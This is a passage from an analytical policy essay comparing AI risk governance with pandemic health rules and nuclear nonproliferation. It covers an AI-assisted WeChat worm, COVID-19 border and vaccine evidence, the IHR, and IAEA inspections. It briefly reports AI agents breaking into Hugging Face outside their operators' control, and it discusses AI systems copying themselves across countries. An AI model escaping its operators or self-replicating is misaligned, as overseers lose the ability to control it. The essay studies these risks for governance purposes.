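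Calif says that its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Its own timeline is longer, with the engineers learning of the flaw on 23 July, having a working attack on 30 July and finishing the worm on 11 August. They reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, on 24 July, and Tencent had blocked the attack for all users by 28 August, 35 days later. For the last 29 of those days, a working attack could still take over accounts.

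In Calif's account, neither government helped find or repair the flaw, although Calif briefed White House officials before publishing. This supports those who doubt that rivals need a treaty, since a company in California and one in China solved the problem themselves. But it depended on Calif's goodwill, and someone else with the same models could have sold or used the flaw. Cooperation was not smooth either, as Calif lost access to its WeChat accounts for several days just after reporting the flaw.

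Outsiders still cannot tell how complete the repair is, because Tencent published no security notice and Calif would not say whether Tencent had removed the flaw or only blocked this way of exploiting it. *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the US-China technology expert Samm Sacks as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". For example, Chinese communities around the world use WeChat, so a delay by Tencent can expose people in Vancouver or Sydney, whose governments cannot repair the app.

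A law can require more openness without a treaty. Since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours when attackers exploit a flaw in one of their products, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The rule applies to products sold in Europe, so it can cover foreign manufacturers too. It would not have covered the WeChat flaw, which no attacker is known to have used. Manufacturers will not have to publish details of repaired flaws until December 2027.

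### What national measures have achieved

Some government measures have worked within their limits. Police and courts can deal with AI-assisted crime when the suspect is within reach. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used chatbots to help write malicious software. The same police could do little about a foreign intelligence service. Nobody has announced the arrest of any known attacker in the cases described earlier.

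Governments can also make their own agencies install patches. An American directive of November 2021 gave federal civilian agencies two weeks, by default, to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were exploiting. Many hospitals take much longer, but two weeks is still slow when a team can write an attack in two days. The directive also doesn't cover private companies or local governments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse where American agencies share information about software flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse is too new to have a track record.

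Testing before release has a better record. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards before the launch. In this case, a government could examine the danger at its source, with help from a foreign ally.

Companies have achieved more of the visible successes. In May 2026 Google said that it had found and stopped the first AI-written attack on a previously unknown flaw. *美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜，通告腾讯后已修正* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an AI system at Microsoft found 16 unknown flaws in Windows, several of which could let an attacker run programs remotely. It also describes an attack recorded by Google in which the intruder was stealing login details on a large scale less than six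 hours after entering a cloud account.

These successes are only indirect evidence for national measures. A state could require its companies to monitor accounts and search their own products, and the examples suggest such a law would do some good. But the companies mostly acted without being required to, and their work protected customers in many countries.

### Harms that nobody sees

Prevented harms are rarely recorded. If a chatbot refuses to help a would-be poisoner who then gives up, the police have no case to record. Failures can be just as hard to detect. A spy who uses an open-weight model carefully may stay inside a network for years, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Most known cases therefore involve closed models with active monitoring, which makes account bans look more effective than they would if researchers could see every attack.

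The record is also too short to be good evidence about the risk of an AI-caused mass-casualty event. Researchers have had none to study, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April 2026, so defenders have faced models that good at hacking for less than a year. If the chance of such a disaster were 20% a year, there would still be an 80% chance of seeing none in a full year. At 5% a year, that chance would be 95%. Less than a year without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is closer to 5% than to 20%.

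Nearly all the evidence concerns cyberattacks, where defenders can repair software after a break-in and a company can cut off an attacker who uses its model. Neither remedy would stop a pathogen once people had begun to carry it across borders. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a rare real case of AI acting outside its operators' control, but one case is too little evidence to judge how well a state would cope with a system that had copied itself into several countries.

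## What pandemics show about national preparedness and international health rules

Infectious diseases crossed borders long before AI existed, so there is much more evidence about how countries cope with them. COVID-19 tested national defences and international rules almost everywhere at once. It appeared within weeks of the first worldwide ranking of how well countries had prepared.

### Preparedness scores and deaths

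The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. The average score was 40.2, and no country was fully prepared, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. New Zealand came 35th with 54.

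The United States then did badly against COVID-19. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) adjusted deaths for the age of each population and found that the United States had only the 41st best result among 57 high-income countries. An early comparison, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), found no correlation between countries' index scores and how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died. NTI replied in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that the top score in a poorly prepared world did not mean a country was ready.

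In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a much larger study in The Lancet, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted for factors that a government can hardly change during a pandemic, such as altitude, income and the age of the population. They then examined which of 28 factors that policy can influence were associated with fewer infections or a lower chance of dying once infected.

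Neither preparedness scores nor measures of health care capacity predicted better results, but trust did. Infections were lower where more people said that most others can be trusted, and where people trusted their government more. If trust caused the difference, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13%. Trust may not be the cause, because countries with little trust also tend to be more unequal and more corrupt. The background factors in the first step of the analysis left about 61% of the differences in infection rates unexplained.

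Early studies made preparation look useless partly because well-prepared countries counted better. A country that tests widely finds more of its infections and records more of its deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* estimates that a 10% higher index score was associated with a 15% higher rate of recorded infections. Bollyky and colleagues had already tried to correct for undercounting, so differences in counting explain their results less well than those of the early studies.

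Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, because these include people who died without a test. For each of 183 countries, they calculated how many people would have died if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. They then took the ratio of the country's estimated excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 to that number. Excess deaths had almost no correlation with the index before this age adjustment (0.11) but a correlation of −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to lose fewer people for their age structure. After allowing for income, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, which is about 12% of the world average of 1.79.

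That result partly restores confidence in the index, but it depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. Many poor countries do not register every death, so researchers estimate the total with models, which give different results. Some of the study team had also worked on the index.

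Better data from Europe are consistent with the reanalysis. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The virus may have reached rich, well-connected countries first, before their preparation had time to help.

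Only the index's risk environment category predicted fewer deaths with all three sets of estimates. This category includes government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in leaders. The United States ranked 30th of the 57 rich countries in it. The country had excellent laboratories, but federal rules delayed early tests and each state chose its own restrictions. Preparation probably saves lives, but a government also has to be able to use what it has prepared, and people have to follow its advice.

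### What closed borders achieved

Among 145 non-island countries and territories, those with higher index scores tended to have fewer age-adjusted excess deaths (a correlation of −0.53), but there was no clear relationship among 49 islands. Small Pacific islands scored very low, but most closed their borders quickly, and one analysis found that Oceania had the lowest excess mortality of any region, according to *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*.

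Border closures did much less where the virus had already spread. China banned travel to and from Wuhan, where the outbreak began, on 23 January 2020. *The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis et al., 2020) simulated the ban with a model that links more than 3,200 areas around the world through flights and ground travel. In the model, the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already travelled to other cities. It cut the cases travellers carried from mainland China to other countries by 77% at first, but the number rose again within weeks as outbreaks grew in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere.

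*Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* reached a similar result using confirmed cases outside China. Reduced travel prevented an estimated 226 exported cases between 28 January and 7 February, about 70% of those expected. For Japan, this meant a median delay of two days before a major epidemic.

The delays are short because infections grow exponentially. If a country lets in a fraction s of the infected travellers who would otherwise arrive, the delay is roughly

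delay = doubling time × log₂(1/s).

Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that infections doubled every 4.2 days. A country that blocked 90% of infected travellers would therefore delay the rise in imported cases by 14 days, and one that blocked 99% would delay it by 28 days. If other measures lengthened the doubling time at the source to 14 days, blocking 90% would delay the rise by about 46 days. Travel bans and measures against transmission thus strengthen each other. In their simulation, with 90% less travel, other countries would still have detected 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. If transmission in China had also fallen by a quarter, they would have detected five a day.

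New Zealand reported its first case on 28 February 2020, closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March and began a strict lockdown less than a week later. It had 1,504 cases and 22 deaths before it eliminated the virus in early June. Modelling in *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* suggests that the timing of the lockdown mattered much more than the timing of the border measures. In the model, starting the lockdown five days earlier would have prevented about 500 cases and 10 deaths.

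New Zealand kept COVID-19 mostly under control until late 2021. Its total deaths from 2020 to 2023 were about what would have been expected without a pandemic, whereas the United States had more than a million excess deaths.

Several conditions made this possible. New Zealand has no land border, so it could quarantine nearly everyone who arrived while freight kept moving. It acted while cases were still few enough to trace, and it could afford to pay people to stay at home. It also obtained vaccines that foreign companies had developed. By mid-December 2021, more than 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses, and the government reopened the border in stages in 2022.

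Hong Kong shows how much the vaccines mattered. It kept out most infections for two years, but many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant began to spread widely there in early 2022. For a few weeks, the city's death rate was among the highest in the world.

Evidence on border closures from larger groups of countries is mixed. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* describes a study that found no evidence in favour of closing borders but a strong link between national lockdowns and slower spread. It also describes an analysis of 166 countries that was more favourable to border closures, especially total ones. Both results make sense if closures help mainly when they come early, cover every route and accompany strict measures at home. Few countries with busy land borders can meet those conditions.

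### How the International Health Regulations work

A country can close its border early only if somebody tells it about an outbreak early. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries, exist largely to ensure that countries get this warning. Governments rewrote them in 2005 after China concealed the first months of the SARS epidemic.

A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event once it learns of it. It asks four questions:

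- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must notify WHO after a single case. WHO can also act on news reports or tips by asking the government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

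WHO's Director-General can then convene a committee of outside experts to advise on whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", but the Director-General makes the decision. If the Director-General declares an emergency, WHO issues recommendations on matters such as screening travellers, but governments are free to ignore them. A government that restricts travel more severely than WHO recommends must explain its health reasons. WHO cannot fine anyone or enter a country uninvited.

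The procedure is now in use for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, caused by the Bundibugyo virus. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the country by 17 November 2026. The Director-General kept the emergency in place that month. The new recommendations call for other countries to assess travellers who may have been exposed to the virus, but aim to avoid unnecessary interference with flights, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

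The same virus reached Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria. In August the committee praised Uganda for controlling it rapidly, with no new cases since mid-July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By November, Kenya and Nigeria were partway through the 42 days without a case that mark the end of an outbreak. These countries contained the virus when the Congo could not, which shows that national capacity matters. But none of them can end the epidemic in the Congo, where fighting keeps health workers away from patients, so all of them could import the virus again.

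### The first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 was a harder test because the virus spread faster and often without symptoms. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from public sources, including a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by then, but nobody published it until 11 January. On 20 January China confirmed that the virus was spreading from person to person.

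WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. It met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared an emergency that day, when WHO knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed these events at the request of WHO's members. Its 2021 report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, concluded that the Director-General could have declared the emergency by 22 January, eight days before he did. An uncontrolled outbreak with a doubling time of 4.2 days grows almost fourfold in eight days. The panel blamed the people applying the rules and also the IHR themselves, which it said require so much checking and confidentiality that WHO struggles to act on early signs.

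Governments lost more time than WHO did. The panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which most countries waited instead of buying equipment and preparing to test. Many reacted only on 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a "pandemic", a term that then had no legal effect under the IHR. An earlier warning would therefore have helped mainly the governments that were ready to act on it.

The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information without waiting for a government's approval, and to send investigators to an outbreak at short notice. Governments have not given WHO a right to enter their countries.

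### COVAX and the supply of vaccines

Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days after a Chinese team published the virus's genome, and Britain began giving the public the first fully tested vaccine in December 2020. But manufacturers still had to make billions of doses, and every government wanted them first.

WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for many countries together. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect the most vulnerable fifth of each participating country's population. It delivered less than half of that on time, reaching its billionth dose only in mid-January 2022. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

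Rich countries signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money to spend. COVAX then relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections soared in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, and the Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November.

COVAX still delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi estimates that these prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year. They also estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each of those countries had vaccinated 20% of its people by the end of 2021, as COVAX intended.

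Vaccine discovery was a best-shot good, but the doses were ordinary goods in short supply. A government that exports doses while its own citizens are dying may lose the next election, whatever it has promised an international fund. COVAX might have done better with funding in place before the pandemic. Factories in more countries might also have helped, because no single export ban could then have stopped so much of its supply.

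### Smallpox, the clearest success

Countries have cooperated much more successfully against a disease when they all expected to gain. The Soviet Union proposed in 1958 that WHO eradicate smallpox. WHO stepped up the campaign in 1967, when 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching the disease. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

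The smallpox campaign brought Cold War rivals together. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the work at WHO. Health workers increasingly searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, instead of trying to vaccinate everyone. From 1967, the campaign cost about $300 million, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading paid roughly two-thirds of it.

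Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, but several features of the disease and its vaccine made success possible. No animal carried the disease. Patients developed an unmistakable rash and rarely infected others before they felt ill, so health workers could find nearly every chain of infection. The vaccine survived tropical heat, a single dose protected people for years, and it left a scar that showed who had received it.

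Incentives also helped. The United States spent far more each year on protecting itself against smallpox than it gave to the campaign, so paying for eradication abroad saved money at home. No government lost anything important by taking part, and none had to trust its rivals much.

The Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox by donating vaccine, but its military was secretly producing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the weapons programme. As other countries stopped vaccinating, their populations became more vulnerable to an attack with smallpox. WHO's inspectors, who had searched villages for patients, had no authority to search military laboratories.

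### South Africa's warning about Omicron

A government that reports an outbreak honestly may suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, soon after scientists in southern Africa identified it. Within two days Britain, the United States and members of the European Union announced restrictions on travel from the region, and dozens of other countries did the same. WHO had advised against blanket bans. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for the quality of its science.

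The bans did little to contain the variant. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions on the region after about three weeks and the United States after about five, because Omicron was by then spreading worldwide. Meanwhile, South Africa's tourist industry lost much of its summer season, and the country's laboratory scientists worried about supplies of chemicals that arrived by air.

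A rough calculation shows how this discourages reporting. Suppose travel bans would cost a country 100, and there is a 60% chance that foreign scientists will discover the variant even if the country stays silent. Reporting costs 100, while silence costs 60 on average. To get a purely selfish government to report, other countries could offer at least 40 in compensation or threaten a penalty of at least 67 for concealment. The penalty must be larger than the compensation because the country would have only a 60% chance of paying it. The IHR provide for neither compensation nor penalties of this kind.

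Real governments have other reasons to report. They may need foreign help or care about the people they would endanger. South Africa reported a new COVID-19 variant even though other countries had restricted travel from it over an earlier one. But China concealed SARS and was slow to share important facts about COVID-19, and it faced no penalty under the IHR for either. The rules work best with governments that would probably have shared information without them.

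### The rules in late 2026

Governments have amended the International Health Regulations since COVID-19, but the changes do little to reduce a country's incentive to hide an outbreak, and they create no penalty for doing so. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems. They also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, and they set up a committee to help countries comply and a mechanism to find money for poorer ones. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

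A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, is meant to fix the problem that COVAX faced. WHO's members adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding and the first of its kind. It is not yet in force. Governments must finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits derived from them before they can sign the treaty, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and medicines they made during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. If all of them had taken part, WHO's share would have been about 2.2 billion, more than COVAX's target. An export ban like India's could still have kept many of those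 doses in the country where they were made.

Poorer countries have reason to insist on the exchange. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement that covers influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and the annex would apply the same idea to other pathogens.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. The following month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish what the world had started. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the September talks moved closer to agreement but did not reach it. Governments were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and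 which pathogens the agreement would cover. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry when so much was at stake.

*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in November that Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who helped lead the talks on the main agreement, is joining the leadership of the annex talks. The new deadline is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if negotiators meet it, more than seven years will have passed since COVID-19 began.

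WHO has also lost its largest funder, the United States. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. WHO has since cut staff and spending. American companies could still agree to supply WHO during a pandemic, but the organisation has lost a member with some of the world's best laboratories. A member can leave by giving a year's notice, so even long-established rules depend on governments continuing to support them.

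### What carries over to AI

The record applies most directly to biological weapons made with help from AI, because these would still be pathogens. Tests, trusted advice and a government able to act would save lives whatever the origin of the disease. A country's isolation would protect it less reliably, because an attacker could release the pathogen inside an island country, or in several cities at once, before anyone had a reason to close a border.

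Filtering at the border looks weak against cyberattacks because it gains so little time. If a worm doubled every ten minutes, as in the earlier WeChat calculation, a filter that stopped 90% of it from entering a country would delay it by about 33 minutes, and one that stopped 99% would delay it by about 66. A government would do better to slow the spread inside the country, for example by dividing networks into sealed sections. Similarly, New Zealand's lockdown mattered more than the timing of its border measures.

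Like South Africa, AI developers can suffer losses when a danger is reported. The American order of June 2026 cost Anthropic 18 days of Fable 5 sales over a single reported jailbreak. A company that expects this response has less reason to tell a government about the next flaw, and a government may hesitate to send warnings through an incident channel if its rivals could respond with sanctions. Rules on AI incidents would therefore need to protect or compensate those who report in good faith, which the IHR fail to do.

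Remedies are easier to share in software than in medicine because a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy. But access to the best models for finding flaws can be scarce. When the United States cut allies off from Anthropic's models, it acted much as India had with vaccines, although the stated reason was security.

Pathogens evolve, but unlike human attackers they cannot use public warnings to adapt deliberately. Under the IHR, governments can therefore share what they know with everyone quickly, whereas the details of a software flaw have to stay within a small group until a patch is ready. Poorer countries outside that group would have a grievance similar to Indonesia's over bird flu.

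Published models also lack the features that made it possible to eradicate smallpox. Health workers could see the rash and trace the patient's contacts, whereas a copy of an open-weight model on a private disk is hidden from outsiders and still works after years in storage. An AI system that copies itself might be easier to find while it is running, because it needs computing power that somebody has to supply, but it could be restarted from a stored copy.

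The country where an outbreak starts seldom gains from its spread. Its own people usually fall ill first, so its government wants the outbreak to end even when it is embarrassed to admit it. A country where an AI system escaped its operators would probably not gain either, so health rules are a reasonable model for warnings about accidents. Other AI harms can benefit their source. By Anthropic's account, the espionage campaign it uncovered in 2025 served the state behind it, and a developer may earn a great deal from a model while people in other countries bear most of the risk. Such states and developers have little reason to volunteer information, so health rules that depend on voluntary reports, with no right to inspect, would reveal little about what they were doing.

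## What nuclear nonproliferation shows about treaties, inspections and enforcement

Nuclear treaties go further than the health rules. They oblige governments to admit inspectors, and a government that breaks them risks sanctions or even attack. Several states have cheated, so there is evidence on how well inspectors detect hidden violations and how other governments respond.

### The bargain and its three supports

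The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gives its members unequal rights. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help anyone else acquire such weapons. All other members promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return may develop nuclear energy. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

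The NPT sets no penalties, so it relies on three supports. The first is safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Countries also use export controls to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules in 1978. Its members, now 48, sell listed equipment only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The rules are not legally binding, and the group can waive them, as it did for India in 2008.

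The third support is enforcement. If the IAEA's 35-nation board finds a country in breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Governments also act outside the UN. An ally can threaten to withdraw its protection, and an enemy can bomb the country's nuclear sites.

### Did the treaty slow the spread?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Four countries had nuclear weapons then, and nine have them today. China and Israel built their first weapons before the NPT took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and North Korea built theirs afterwards, as did South Africa, which later dismantled them. Six countries therefore became nuclear powers in the 25 years before 1970, about one every four years, compared with four in the 56 years since, or one every 14 years.

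That slowdown does not show that the treaty worked. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to describe a frightening future. Many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one, and those countries were the most likely to join.

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can make the treaty look highly effective even when it has changed nothing. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have almost no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are strongly interested. All 80 uninterested countries join the treaty, but only five of the interested ones do. Suppose also that joining has no effect, and that 1% of the uninterested countries and 30% of the interested ones start a weapons programme. About 3% of members will then start one, compared with 30% of non-members.

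Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each country's willingness to commit itself to the NPT from its record of joining other treaties, much as political scientists place legislators on a left-right scale from their votes. After accounting for this willingness, they found that members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

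This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the estimate may miss the most important factor, a leader's secret desire for a bomb, because such a leader can still sign treaties on trade or the environment. By the 1990s there were also very few non-members left to compare, and countries such as India and Israel differed from most members in many other ways. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, examines whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. It compares 13 quantitative studies and reports that their results vary.

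The treaty could plausibly restrain governments. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* cites Fuhrmann and Lupu, who argue that the NPT reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing and worsens the consequences of cheating. It adds that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense, since North Korea separated plutonium for its weapons programme while it was a member.

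### Other explanations for the slowdown

Some countries may not have needed a bomb because an ally promised to defend them with its own. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that countries with such a guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan fit this pattern, but Britain and France both built arsenals while allied to the United States.

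In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that researchers underrate sanctions because they look only at countries that went ahead with a weapons programme. Suppose ten governments want a bomb, but eight depend so heavily on American trade or protection that they never start. The other two start, and sanctions fail to stop them. A researcher who studied only those two would conclude that sanctions never work, even though the threat of sanctions had deterred the other eight.

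Miller finds support for this in data from 1950 to 2000. American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and most of the governments that started weapons programmes after that were isolated. Miller also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. South Korea was trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the mid-1970s when the United States threatened its alliance with Seoul. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase soon afterwards. Taiwan had joined the treaty in 1970 but worked towards a bomb anyway. The United States forced it to stop in the 1970s and again in 1988, after an informant revealed that the work had continued.

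In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the treaty was a product of collusion between the two superpowers to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb. In their account, each superpower restrained its own allies and clients on the understanding that the other would do the same. Vaynman's later proposal for an AI cartel of leading states and companies follows similar reasoning.

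The superpowers sometimes cooperated in this way during the Cold War, because neither wanted another nuclear power. In 1977 the Soviet Union noticed that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States. American satellites confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test.

Rivals have been reluctant to give up an advantage over each other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping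 the further spread of nuclear weapons.

The NPT let the superpowers keep building weapons, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from fewer than 40,000 when the treaty took effect to about 70,000 in 1986. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI away from others, but a poor one for an agreement to limit their own frontier models. The United States and Russia have limited their arsenals through separate treaties, and the last of these, New START, has expired.

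### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises that share to 3 to 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium, the other common bomb material, forms inside reactors, and a state has to separate it from spent fuel.

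Inspectors check a state's declarations much as auditors check a company's accounts. For each plant and period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock).

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure samples themselves and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits. The IAEA bases its goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses. The detection goal is the time within which inspectors should notice that this amount is missing.

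| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the IAEA estimates this at one to three weeks, or less if the material is already metal. A state that starts just after an inspection could therefore finish before the next monthly visit.

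Measurement errors cause another problem at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. More frequent balances help, but inspectors also depend heavily on cameras and on being there in person.

### Cheating that inspectors missed

Iraq showed in 1991 that a state could pass nuclear inspections while building a secret programme. Inspectors had visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment at sites it had not declared and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers and a defector told them what to look for.

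Libya, an NPT member since 1975, bought its programme from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. In the 1970s Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Many of Libya's parts came from a factory in Malaysia and travelled through Dubai. Libya also bought drawings of a bomb.

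American and British spies tracked the network, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya to an Italian port. That December, Libya renounced its programme, which inspectors had not discovered. Libya also wanted relief from sanctions, and the United States had just invaded Iraq, so nobody can say how much the seizure influenced the decision.

Supplier controls are close to a weakest-link good, since a smuggler can buy from whichever country checks least. They still have some value. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to acquire weapons. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) counters that small teams with ordinary tools have built simple centrifuges without much foreign help. The controls pushed Libya towards a black market that foreign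 spies could watch.

### Cheating that inspectors caught

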